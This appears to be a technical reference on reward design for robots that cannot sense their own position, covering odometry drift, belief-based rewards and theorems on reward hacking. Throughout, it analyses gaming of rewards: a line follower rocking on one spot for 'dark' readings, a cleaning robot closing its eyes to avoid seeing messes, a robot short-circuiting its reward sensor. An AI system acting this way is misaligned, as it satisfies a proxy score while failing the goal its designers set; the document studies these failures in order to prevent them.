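# Reward design for robots that cannot reliably sense their own position

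## What a reward needs and what a robot can sense

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program scores each step with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total reward. Reward design is the work of choosing how to score each step. The reward a designer wants for a robot often depends on the robot's position or speed, and many robots cannot measure either one well.

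A small two-wheeled robot has to follow a black line across a white floor. Its only sensor points at the floor and measures how much light comes back. It has no map and no means of locating itself. Ten times a second, its controller picks one of three commands: forward, left or right. These commands are the robot's *actions*, and the rule that picks them is its *policy*. The *state* is the full physical situation, including where the robot is on the line, which way it points, how fast it moves and whether its wheels grip. The *observation* is the sensor output, here a single brightness value.

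The designer would like to reward each centimetre of progress along the line. This is the *true reward*, the one the designer would give with full knowledge of the state. The learning algorithm receives the *computed reward*, a number that a program must calculate from the available data.

The algorithm maximises more than the next reward. Its target is the *return*, the sum of all rewards to come, in which each further step counts for a little less:

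G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that the return can be read as the total reward expected from a run that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. In a corridor task in Smart and Kaelbling's *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots*, a robot received a reward of 10 for reaching the end of the corridor and nothing anywhere else, with γ = 0.99. From 80 steps away that reward is worth 10 × 0.99⁸⁰, or about 4.5, and from 100 steps away about 3.7. Shorter routes therefore have higher returns, even though the reward has no term for speed. That robot had a laser range-finder, and its learning system received the distance to the end of the corridor as an input, whereas the line follower has no such sensor or input.

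### The two decision processes

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which Kaelbling and colleagues write as a tuple (S, A, T, R). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy maps states to actions, so the robot must always know s to follow it.

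The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops that assumption. It adds a set of possible observations, Ω, and a function O(s′, a, o) that gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The ordinary process is the special case in which the observation is identical to the state, as *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) puts it. The other four parts are unchanged, so R is still a function of the state, although the robot now has only observations.

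The line follower's light sensor reads "dark" and its command is "forward" both when it rolls along the line at 5 cm per second and when it is stuck against a table leg on the line with its wheels spinning. At ten steps a second, the true reward is half a centimetre of progress per step when the robot is rolling and zero when it is stuck. Any formula that uses only the reading and the command returns the same number for both situations, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. Including past readings and commands does not help if the readings have all been "dark" and the commands have all been "forward".

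When observations carry more information, a robot can maintain a *belief*, a probability distribution over states that it updates after every action and observation. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look alike. The robot is equally likely to start in any of those three, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. After the robot commands "east" and does not observe the goal, the probabilities for cells 1, 2 and 4 are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second "east" without the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot can therefore infer that it is probably in the last cell without a sensor that measures position.

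A belief also yields a reward. One averages the true reward over the states, weighted by their probabilities:

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

Averaging the reward over the robot's belief gives the true expected reward if the belief comes from a correct model of motion and sensing. The same paper gives this answer to the objection that such a reward is given merely for believing that the robot is in a good place. If the model is wrong, however, the computed reward can be wrong too. Suppose that the robot stands one cell west of the goal, that no sensor marks the goal, and that arriving there is worth 1. After one "east" command, the belief gives an expected reward of 0.9. If the floor is wet, which a robot with poor sensing is likely to miss, and the move succeeds only half the time, the true expected reward is 0.5, so the computed reward is 0.4 too high on every such attempt.

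### What the sensors measure and how they err

A wheel encoder measures how far a wheel has turned. In the simplest design a disc with holes rotates past a light beam. Olson (2004), in *A Primer on Odometry and Motor Control*, points out that such an encoder cannot tell forward from backward, and that a hole at rest halfway across the beam can make a stationary wheel appear to turn. Encoders with two offset beams cure both faults. *Odometry* is the estimate of motion that one builds from wheel turns or leg movements. For a robot with two driven wheels a distance B apart, which roll distances d_left and d_right in a short interval, the steps are:

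- distance travelled: d = (d_left + d_right) / 2
- change of heading: φ = (d_right − d_left) / B
- new position: x′ = x + d cos θ, y′ = y + d sin θ, where θ is the old heading
- new heading: θ′ = θ + φ

These equations hold as long as the wheels roll. *Slip* is wheel or foot motion that does not move the body as odometry assumes. Olson's robot had wheels 0.45 m apart. If its right wheel spins through one extra centimetre in a corner, the error in distance is only half a centimetre, but the error in heading is 0.01 / 0.45 = 0.022 radians, or 1.3 degrees. After 10 m of straight driving, the estimated position is 22 cm to one side of the real one. Olson singles out heading as the damaging error because it affects every later position estimate. Wrong values for the wheel diameters or for B also make the estimated path veer steadily. Even with good encoders and hand-tuned constants, Olson's estimated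 path for a 200 m drive had ends that were visibly apart, although the robot had returned to roughly where it started.

Wheel slip can matter more for a reward when a robot drives straight than when it turns. If the robot pushes against a wall with both wheels spinning, its encoder counts look like steady progress.

Legged robots use the same idea with joints in place of wheels. From the joint angles and their rates, a program computes how fast each foot moves relative to the body. It assumes that a foot on the ground does not slip, so the body must be moving at the opposite velocity. For example, if the foot moves backward relative to the body at 0.5 m/s, the program estimates that the body is advancing at 0.5 m/s. If the foot is actually sliding backward over the floor at 0.2 m/s, the body advances at only 0.3 m/s, and the estimate is two thirds too high. *Multi-IMU Sensor Fusion for Legged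 Robots* (2025) identifies this no-slip assumption as a source of large position drift, and *Interacting Multiple Model Proprioceptive Odometry for Legged Robots* (2026) adds the bending of the leg links under load as another source.

Position error varies considerably between robots. *Contact-Anchored Proprioceptive Odometry for Legged and Wheel-Legged Robots* (2026) describes an estimator that uses only motor measurements and inertial sensors. One robot finished a loop of about 200 m with an error of 0.16 m. Another finished a loop of about 700 m with an error of 7.68 m, more than ten times as large per metre. Loops may also understate an estimator's error, since some errors made on the way out cancel on the way back.

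A contact switch gives a single bit of information. On a bumper, it shows that the robot has touched something, but not what or where. On a foot, it shows that the foot is bearing load, but a loaded foot can still slide. In *OCELOT*, Girgin and Kilic (2026) therefore run two detectors in parallel on every foot. One uses force to confirm contact, and the other tests whether the foot's estimated velocity is close to zero.

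Inertial sensors combine accelerometers, which measure acceleration, with gyroscopes, which measure the rate of turn. A program adds up accelerations over time to get velocity, and adds up velocities to get position. Small errors add up too, which is called *drift*. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained simulated humanoid robots to walk at 0.5 m/s in 12-second episodes, using a reward that included a velocity estimate computed this way. Their simulated accelerometer had no noise or bias. A constant bias of 0.02 m/s² would make the velocity estimate wrong by 0.24 m/s at the end of an episode, about half the commanded speed, and a position computed from it wrong by 1.4 m. An error of one degree in the estimated tilt would have a larger effect. Because an accelerometer also measures gravity, the tilt error would add about 0.17 m/s² to the horizontal reading, producing a velocity error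 of about 2 m/s after 12 seconds. Bohlinger and Peters expect such errors to accumulate in their reward on a real robot, but they have not yet tested it on one.

A heading computed by summing gyroscope readings drifts in the same way. Gravity provides a fixed reference for roll and pitch, the two tilt angles, but yaw, the direction the robot faces, has no such reference.

Cameras and laser range-finders measure the surroundings, so they can correct drift. But a method that tracks image features from frame to frame loses track of them on smooth, uniform ground, and two places that look alike give the same reading. NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers combined wheel encoders, which suffer from slip in sand, with stereo cameras, which failed to track over smooth, flat areas. Combining sensors does not always remove the error. According to *AirLeg* (2026), a leg-odometry model that learns online from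 camera or laser estimates tends to inherit their errors, especially when visibility is poor.

Satellite positioning doesn't drift, because each fix is independent of the robot's past motion. But an ordinary receiver is accurate only to a few metres under open sky, which is too coarse to show whether a robot is on a line 2 cm wide. It does worse between tall buildings and is of little use indoors. External tracking is more accurate. A motion-capture system uses fixed cameras around a room to follow markers on the robot and compute its position, typically to within millimetres. The system works only inside that room, and only while enough cameras have a clear view of the markers.

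### Two different things can lack the position

Poor sensing can leave the policy without the position it needs to act well, or leave the training process without the position it needs to compute the reward. Discussions of partial observability often conflate these two problems. This reference is about the second.

One experiment separates them cleanly. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to walk on real ground. Its policy received eight motor angles, roll and pitch, and the rates of change of those two tilt angles. It received neither position nor forward speed, and the researchers left yaw out because it drifts quickly. To make up for delays and missing information, they added the last five observations and actions to the input. The reward came from elsewhere. A motion-capture system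 measured the robot's position, and a separate program computed

reward = 1.0 × (distance gained) − 0.05 × (joint acceleration) − 0.5 × (roll) − 1.0 × (front legs folded under)

and passed it to the learning algorithm. After about two hours and 400 attempts the robot walked at 0.32 m/s.

Only the first term needed the motion-capture system. The program could compute the other three from the commands, the inertial sensor and the motor encoders. Without motion capture during training, the policy would have had the same inputs but no reason to walk, because standing still with its legs well positioned would have incurred no penalty. The robot doesn't need the cameras after training, so the policy can run without position data even if its reward depended on them.

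The usual remedies for partial observability are a memory of past observations or a neural network that learns to keep one. These help a policy choose actions, but the algorithm that trains the policy still assumes that the reward is supplied.

The monitored Markov decision process models the opposite case, in which the reward may be hidden. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, contrast it with a POMDP, which hides the state. Their example is a robot that waters house plants and learns from its owner's feedback, which stops when the owner goes out. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) mentions rewards that become observable only in areas with instruments. A robot that walks out of its motion-capture room fits this description.

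Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested the plant-watering case on a simulated 10-by-10 grid with eight plants. The robot could ask to see its reward, for a penalty of 0.2 per step. When the algorithm counted every unseen reward as zero, the robot learned to ask all the time. When the algorithm discarded the steps without a visible reward, the robot learned to ask whenever it watered. When the algorithm trained a model to predict the missing rewards, the robot soon stopped asking and watered well. They also found that such a model can predict wrongly in situations where nobody ever observed a reward.

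The theory behind the monitored process assumes a truthful monitor, meaning that the algorithm receives either the true reward or a blank. The line follower's situation is worse, because its computed reward is always a number and nothing marks the steps on which that number is wrong. If the true reward is never visible, the problem is hopeless under the theory, because every policy is optimal for some reward function consistent with everything observed, so the designer has to supply information from another source.

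A reward can come from four main sources. The designer can measure the robot's true position during training only, as Haarnoja and colleagues did. Researchers call such data *privileged information* because the robot does not have it in use. An *action-based reward* depends only on the robot's commands, not their results, such as one point for every "forward". A *sensor proxy* is a hand-written reward based on readings that usually go along with the goal, such as a point for every "dark". A *learned reward* is the output of a model trained on examples, labels, comparisons or videos. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues used most of these in the projects they review in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). For instance, they used an inertial sensor on a door to measure its angle, and gripper positions together with before-and-after images to judge whether a grasp had succeeded.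 They concluded that none of their methods would necessarily carry over to every task. In many of their examples, a robot arm's own position is known well but the state of an object is poorly observed, so these examples apply to a lost mobile robot only by analogy.

A robot can score well on any of these substitutes without achieving the goal. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the computed reward while failing to earn the true reward. It requires no intent or cleverness, because the learning algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. If the line follower gets a point for every dark reading, it can rock left and right over one spot and collect 600 points a minute without getting anywhere. If it gets a point for every "forward", it can keep scoring by pushing against the table leg until its battery runs out. Real robots have done similar things. For example, a Lego Mindstorms robot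 earned its reward by zigzagging backwards along its track.

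## Why a reward computed from poor sensing can be exploited

Whether training leads the line follower to rock on one spot for its "dark" readings or to follow the line depends on how the errors in the computed reward add up over a run. For a state s and an action a, the *reward error* is

e(s, a) = (expected computed reward for taking a in s) − R(s, a)

where R is the true reward and the expectation averages over sensor noise. A positive error overpays the robot and a negative error underpays it.

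### How errors add up over a run

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the expected return of a policy π as a sum over states and actions:

J(π) = Σ F(s, a) R(s, a)

F(s, a) is the policy's *discounted visit count*. It is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ. The visit counts depend on the policy but not on the reward, so replacing R with R + e gives the computed return:

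J_computed(π) = Σ F(s, a) [R(s, a) + e(s, a)] = J(π) + Σ F(s, a) e(s, a)

A policy's computed return is therefore its true return plus its discounted sum of errors. The formula requires the expected computed reward to depend only on s and a. A reward based on odometry also depends on the heading error that has built up since the start of the run, so the state must then include that error.

Training compares policies by their computed returns. The difference between two policies' computed returns equals the difference between their true returns plus the difference between their summed reward errors, so errors do harm only if they favour one policy over another.

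If noise averages to zero whatever the robot does, e is zero everywhere. Such noise slows learning but doesn't change the ranking of policies. Suppose one policy gains 5 cm more per run than another, and noise gives each run's score a standard deviation of 20 cm. Each policy then needs about 130 runs before the gap is twice its standard error. With half the noise, each policy needs only 32 runs.

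Noise must average to zero in the reward as well as in the sensor. Suppose a program rewards the distance between successive position fixes, ignoring direction, and each fix has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 cm along the line. A robot standing still then receives an average reward of 1.13 cm per step, and a robot advancing 0.5 cm per step receives 1.20 cm, so 0.5 cm of real movement adds only 0.07 cm to the reward. Rewarding the signed change in position avoids this because forward and backward errors cancel.

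A constant error is harmless if every episode has the same length, since it adds the same amount to every policy's return, but it matters when the robot can control when the episode ends. In Smart and Kaelbling's corridor task, reaching the end gave a reward of 10, and γ was 0.99. If a faulty program added 0.2 to every step before arrival, a robot that never arrived would collect 0.2 / 0.01 = 20. A robot that drove 80 steps to the end would collect only 15.5, with 11.0 from the error and 4.5 from the discounted reward, so training would favour staying away. This happens whenever the error exceeds 0.1 per step, whatever the distance. If the program instead subtracted 0.2 per step, driving to the end would score −6.6, and a robot that could end the episode at once, for example by triggering an emergency stop, would score higher by doing so.

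A sensing error that depends on the robot's behaviour can reverse the ranking of two policies even when no run ends early. Suppose a sensor proxy gives the line follower a reward of 0.5 for every "dark" reading, to match its normal progress of half a centimetre per step. One policy follows the line and reads "dark" on nine steps in ten, because the sensor swings over the edge in bends. Another rocks on the spot and always reads "dark". With γ = 0.99 and a run that never ends, the discounted number of steps is 100, so the proxy return is about 45 for following the line and 50 for rocking on the spot.

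| Policy | True return | Sum of errors | Computed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the line | 50 | −5 | 45 |
| Rocks on the spot | 0 | +50 | 50 |

A designer who tests the proxy only on the policy that follows the line will find it accurate, because it understates that policy's return by just a tenth. The large error occurs in behaviour that this policy never produces.

If the designer could guarantee that no reward error exceeds some small ε, errors could reverse the ranking of two policies only if their true returns differed by less than 2ε / (1 − γ). With ε = 0.05 cm and γ = 0.99, this threshold is 10 cm on a scale of 50 cm. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) considered an assumption of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* and rejected it because all of their examples violate it. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits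 its reward sensor, which then outputs the maximum reward. The rocking line follower also violates the assumption, with an error as large as the highest true reward.

Some learning algorithms tolerate badly wrong rewards, but only if most samples for each state and action are genuine, so that the algorithm can limit the influence of the rest. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) assumes that at each step, independently and with a fixed probability, an arbitrary reward replaces the genuine one. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also allows the observed next state to be corrupted in this way. When a robot is stuck against a table leg, every sample is wrong in the same direction, so the algorithm has no genuine samples to offset the bad ones.

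### Three sources of error

Different states can produce the same sensor reading. Suppose a designer records some runs, measures the robot's progress with a ruler, and finds that on steps with a "dark" reading and a "forward" command, the robot was stuck one time in twenty and otherwise moved 0.5 cm. The best single reward for that combination is the average progress, 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 cm. This is 0.025 too low for a rolling robot and 0.475 too high for a stuck one, and over the recorded runs these errors cancel exactly. They stop cancelling once training changes how often the robot gets stuck. A robot that stays stuck receives 0.475 on every step, as much as one rolling forward. The rolling robot also has to get round bends, and if its turns and "white" readings are rewarded less, the stuck robot receives more reward overall.

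An estimator can also have a steady bias. If a wheel is 5% smaller than the program assumes, odometry overstates every distance by about 5%. If the reward is proportional to distance, this doesn't change which behaviour earns the most, but if the reward also has a penalty for energy use, the penalty counts for relatively less. A bias does more damage when the reward has a target. If a robot earns most at an estimated speed of 0.5 m/s, and the estimate is always 0.1 m/s too high, training favours a true speed of 0.4 m/s. A bias that is present only in some places can attract the robot to them. Suppose a legged robot can walk at 0.4 m/s on carpet, or at 0.3 m/s on slippery tiles, where its sliding feet make leg odometry report 0.5 m/s. A reward for estimated speed then favours the tiles.

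The robot's own actions can change what its sensor reports. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes. The robot might close its eyes, or cover messes with something it cannot see through. Suppose the office has three messes, each visible mess gives a reward of −1 per step, and the robot needs 20 steps to clean up each one. With γ = 0.99, cleaning gives a return of about −97. If the robot closes its eyes at once, the computed return is 0, but the true return is −300 because all three messes remain.

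Amodei and colleagues point out that capping the reward does not stop the robot from closing its eyes. A cap removes only unusually high rewards, and a robot with closed eyes gets the same reward as one in a clean office. The line follower can similarly stop with its sensor hanging over the edge of a table, where so little light comes back that the sensor reads "dark".

### Paying for a belief

A reward based on a belief removes the incentive to close the eyes, provided that the belief is correct. This is the ρ(b, a) of Kaelbling and colleagues, the true reward averaged over the belief. A correct belief gives each state its actual probability, given the history h of past actions and observations: b(s) = Pr(s | h). Since the policy chooses a from the same history, averaging over all histories gives

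E[ρ(b, a)] = Σₕ Pr(h) Σₛ Pr(s | h) R(s, a) = E[R(s, a)]

This holds at every step and for every policy, so each policy's computed return equals its true return in expectation. The computed reward can still be wrong at individual steps. For example, a robot that has just become stuck receives too much reward for a while. These errors average out over many runs of any one policy.

When the cleaning robot blocks its own view, a correct belief still includes the three messes, and the reward stays at −3 per step. The line follower's belief can also reflect the layout of the track. Suppose the track bends at least once every metre, and the robot has read "dark" and commanded "forward" for a minute. At 5 cm per second it should have covered three metres, so it has almost certainly hit something. The belief shifts towards "stuck" and the reward falls towards zero, whereas the fixed reward of 0.475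 would have continued.

The derivation fails if the policy receives information that isn't used to compute the belief. Suppose the policy receives a bumper signal, but the program that computes the belief doesn't use it. The policy can then learn to keep pushing when the bumper is pressed and the belief still assigns a high probability to "rolling".

Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that this construction always yields a reward, in terms of actions and observations, that is equivalent to the true objective, but say that such a reward often involves complicated long-term dependencies and is too hard to use in practice. A belief about which of four corridor cells the robot is in takes four numbers, while a belief on a real floor has to cover position, heading, speed and grip.

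A wrong model brings back the incentive to exploit the reward. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example using a *reward machine*, a small state machine that tracks progress through a task from events such as "dishes washed". A household robot must make sure the kitchen chores are done. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot cannot check from outside the kitchen. A common update rule treats that one-third chance as fresh evidence on every step. After t steps in the hallway, the estimated probability that the dishes were washed is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ, which is 87% after five steps and 98% after ten, although the correct figure is still one third. If the robot were rewarded according to this belief, waiting in the hallway would yield almost as much reward as doing the chores.

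One third is the best estimate available from outside the kitchen. The error comes from treating repeated estimates of the same fact as independent. A mining robot in the same paper makes this mistake when it digs repeatedly in one square. If it gives the square a 60% chance of holding gold, the rule raises the probability of having found some to 84% after two digs and 94% after three. The probability should stay at 60%, because either every dig there yields gold or none does. A line follower's program would make the same mistake if it counted a hundred "dark" readings from one spot as independent evidence of being on the line.

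Rounding a belief to its most likely value creates another loophole. Li and colleagues describe a car that can only see ahead and must not cross a junction on red. If the light is usually green, a program that rounds each uncertain event to "true" or "false" never records a red light while the car is reversing. The car therefore has an incentive to back through the junction without waiting.

The follow-up, *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), compares ways of computing these beliefs about progress through the task. Rounding event probabilities to true or false can give wrong beliefs under partial observability, and so can treating events as independent, even when the probabilities are ideal. A model that predicts progress directly from the whole history can be exact. In this framework, the policy is trained on the true reward and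 uses the belief only as an input.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns the reward machine from noisy event detections and gives extra guiding rewards computed from the belief. It performed about as well as methods with a handcrafted machine, and better than policies that used a recurrent neural network as memory. But the algorithm also receives a correct signal of whether each episode reached the goal. A robot with no outside measurement lacks that check, so errors in its belief would go uncorrected.

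### How often two rewards disagree

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if they rank some two policies in the set in opposite order, as happens with the policies in the table above. A computed reward can omit part of the true reward and still be *unhackable*, meaning that no such pair exists. In one of their examples, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A computed reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, but rewarding only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic (true reward 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (true reward 2).

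Their main theorem shows that unhackable pairs of rewards are rare on large sets of policies. It applies to Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and every state reachable. If the set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it must be equivalent on it. If a policy is in an open set, so is every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in action probabilities. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same return, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies identically.

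The proof relies on a return being a weighted sum of visit counts, so each non-trivial reward has one direction of steepest increase in the space of visit counts. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. An open set of visit counts allows small changes in every direction, including this one.

Considering only good policies does not avoid the theorem, because it also covers the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best return. It covers the set of all nearly deterministic policies too. For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward is unhackable with at least one other reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to this result the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

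The theorem does not directly cover a robot with poor sensing. Such a robot must use the same action probabilities in all states that give it the same history of readings, so the designer cannot vary its behaviour in each state separately, and its possible policies need not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues give one example of an infinite policy set with no open subset that allows a non-trivial unhackable pair, and another that does not. They also stress that a hackable pair is far from guaranteed to be hacked. Training may never reach the policies on which the rewards disagree, and the theorem does not show how large the disagreement is. For the line follower, the two policies in the table are stronger evidence than the theorem because they are concrete and the robot can carry out both.

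*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for wrong models of motion, which matters because every belief depends on such a model. On any set of policies that contains an open set, two non-trivial, non-equivalent models must rank some pair of policies in opposite order. The paper also gives a tight bound on the size of the disagreement, for rewards between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any outcome of one step, and let H = 1 / (1 − γ). The models cannot rank two policies in opposite order with both gaps larger than

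ε = H(H − 1) / (H − 1 + 1/δ)

With γ = 0.99, returns go up to 100, and a model wrong by at most δ = 0.001 still allows opposite rankings with gaps of up to about 9. In the earlier wet-floor example, δ is 0.4 and the bound rises to about 98, which rules out almost nothing. A shorter horizon tightens the bound considerably, to 0.09 on a scale of 10 when γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001. The paper leaves partially observable problems to future work.

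More recent research also uses a weaker definition of hacking, which compares the trained policy with an existing *reference policy*. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out this definition, which comes from Laidlaw and colleagues. The computed reward must correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the computed reward produces a lower true return than the reference policy has.

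A hand-written line-following controller could serve as the reference. While it drives, dark readings mostly coincide with progress, so the proxy passes the correlation test. A policy that then learns to rock in place makes less progress than the controller, so it has hacked the reward. Falling short of the best possible progress does not count as hacking if the policy still beats the controller.

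*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a remedy that the same researchers proposed. The remedy penalises the new policy for departing from the reference policy's distribution of visits, and it gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty would discourage rocking in place, which the controller never does, but also any better way of driving that differs greatly from the controller's.

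### What a robot can learn from corrupted rewards

Even a learning system that accounts for false rewards can fail to find the true ones. Everitt and colleagues model the problem as a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the learner observes. They measure performance by *regret*, which is how much less true reward a policy collects than the best policy one could choose knowing the true rewards.

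Their first result is that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the learner observes the same rewards. A policy that does well in one world therefore does badly in the other. In the shower example, the robot cannot tell whether the shower's reward is false or is the only correct one.

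Everitt and colleagues show that ordinary learning can still fail under stronger assumptions. They suppose that only a few states are corrupt, that the robot can reach every state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. They then construct cases in which the average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. The same holds for an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises its estimate of the true reward. All the evidence about a state comes from that state, so nothing contradicts a false high reward.

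A *quantilising* agent uses randomness to limit the loss from false rewards. It visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. If a share p of all states is corrupt, its average regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √p)² with the right threshold. This bound is about 0.06 for p = 0.1% and 0.53 for p = 10%. The guarantee is useful only when false rewards are rare, but a robot that earns reward for spinning its wheels could find one next to every wall and piece of furniture. Everitt and colleagues also give a version for robots that cannot stay in one rewarding state, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

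The other positive result concerns *decoupled feedback*, which lets the learner observe a state's reward while it is in another state. Suppose that at most q states are corrupt, and that corruption depends on the state the learner is in when it receives the feedback. The learner can then find every state's true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, in which case a majority vote gives the right answer. The average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward then falls to zero over time. Everitt and colleagues suggest, for example, that a supervisor could evaluate situations once the robot is back in the lab.

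Both positive results assume that the learner knows which state it is in. A robot that cannot locate itself cannot return to a chosen state or match the supervisor's judgement to the right place, so someone else has to track its position. The feedback must also come from a source that does not share the robot's errors. Ten programs that estimate progress from the same wheel encoders would all register movement while the robot stood still at the table leg. A majority vote among them would be wrong, but an overhead camera would show that the robot was not moving.

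## Measuring the true position during training only

A designer can avoid much of this trouble by giving the training program the robot's true position while the robot learns. The position can come from a simulator, a laboratory tracking system, or extra sensors on relevant objects.

### Simulators, tracked rooms and sensors on objects

A simulator has to compute the robot's position and speed to advance the scene at all, so a reward program can read them at no extra cost. Language models can even write the reward code from the simulator's list of variables. A common reward for a walking robot compares its true speed v with the commanded speed v*:

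r = exp(−(v − v*)² / σ)

With σ = 0.25 m²/s² and a command of 0.5 m/s, a robot moving at the commanded speed earns 1 per step and a robot standing still earns 0.37. A robot whose feet slip without moving its body also earns 0.37, because v is the body's actual speed, not an estimate from the legs.

Simulation also makes it easier to give a robot a lot of practice. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated low-cost arm 900,000 steps of practice. They gave a physical arm of the same type 1,200 steps, which took about 20 minutes. At that rate, the physical arm would need about 250 hours to complete 900,000 steps.

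The main drawback is the work of building a simulator, and the reward is exact only within that simulator. If the simulated floor grips better than the real one, training can reward a gait that slips in reality. Hu and colleagues add that cameras, depth sensors, touch and contact are all hard to simulate well, so behaviour that depends closely on a sensor's limits transfers poorly to the real robot. This is a problem for a robot with poor position sensing, which has to work around such limits.

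Policies trained with privileged simulator data run on physical robots, including legged ones. Manufacturers seldom publish their reward functions, so it is hard to establish how many robots in commercial use in 2026 learned from rewards computed from the simulator's state.

A tracked room avoids the simulator's errors because the robot practises on a real floor. The Minitaur's reward for distance came from such a room. The room costs money, takes time to calibrate and limits how far the robot can go. At the Minitaur's 0.32 m/s, a robot crosses a 5 m room in 16 seconds and then has to turn round or wait for someone to carry it back. A virtual-reality headset tracks its own motion, so fixing one to the robot is a cheaper way to measure position, and researchers have compared one with an onboard estimator.

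When the cameras lose track of the robot, marking the reward as missing is safer than calculating it from the last known position. Suppose a robot walks at 0.3 m/s and the cameras lose its markers for two seconds. If the program keeps using the last known position, the robot earns no reward for two seconds and is then credited with 60 cm of progress in a single step. If the run ends during the gap, the robot is never credited with the distance it walked after the cameras lost it.

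Sensors on objects serve the same purpose for robot arms. In one task from Hu and colleagues, an arm has to pick up a 2 cm piece of candy "blind". Its policy receives the candy's starting position and the arm's own joint positions, but no updates if the candy moves. During training, a depth camera tracks the candy by its colour, and the reward has three terms:

- a penalty equal to the distance between the gripper and the candy
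- a bonus for a firm grasp, which the program infers when the gripper cannot close as far as commanded
- a larger bonus when the gripper has a firm grasp and is more than 7 cm above the arm's base

Only the distance penalty needs the camera. The bonuses depend on the arm's joint readings, so they would reward lifting the wrong object as much as lifting the right one.

Learning usually stops when the robot leaves the instrumented place, because the reward program no longer receives the measured position. The policy keeps working, but it cannot adapt to a worn tyre or a new carpet. Without the camera, the arm could still collect its two bonuses, but it would have no guidance towards the candy.

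### Rewards that depend on what the policy cannot see

Even in the laboratory, a reward based on the true state creates a problem for learning. Many algorithms evaluate actions using a *value function*, a learned estimate of future return. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the situation in which the robot took it.

Suppose the line follower is rewarded for its true progress, measured by an overhead camera. As before, the robot is stuck in one in twenty of the steps where the reading is "dark" and the command is "forward", and suppose a stuck robot never gets free. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 50 cm for a rolling robot and 0 for a stuck one. A value function that receives only the reading predicts the average, 47.5 cm. "Forward" then appears to gain 2.5 cm whenever the robot is rolling and lose 47.5 cm whenever it is stuck, although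 the command did not cause the difference. These errors average out over many steps, but their standard deviation of about 11 cm slows learning.

A *privileged value function* also receives the true state during training. It predicts 50 for the rolling robot and 0 for the stuck one, which removes this noise. The policy still receives only the sensor readings.

A second error does not shrink with more data. Many algorithms train a value function by *bootstrapping*, which sets the value of each step to its reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next step. Suppose the line follower has a bumper that clicks once when it hits the table leg and then goes silent. The robot will never make progress again, so the correct value at the click is 0. But the next reading is an ordinary "dark", with a value of 47.5, so bootstrapping gives the click a value of 0.99 × 47.5, about 47, and the estimated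 value barely drops when the robot crashes.

Giving the value function the last five readings barely helps. The crash still has a value of about 45, because the click drops out of memory after five steps. Hu and colleagues prove that bootstrapping can give wrong values whenever the policy's input leaves out something about the state that affects later rewards. They also show that the error disappears when the value function receives both the state and the policy's input.

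Their method, *asymmetric advantage weighted regression*, trains a policy to imitate recorded actions and gives the better ones more weight:

weight = exp(A(s, z, a) / β)

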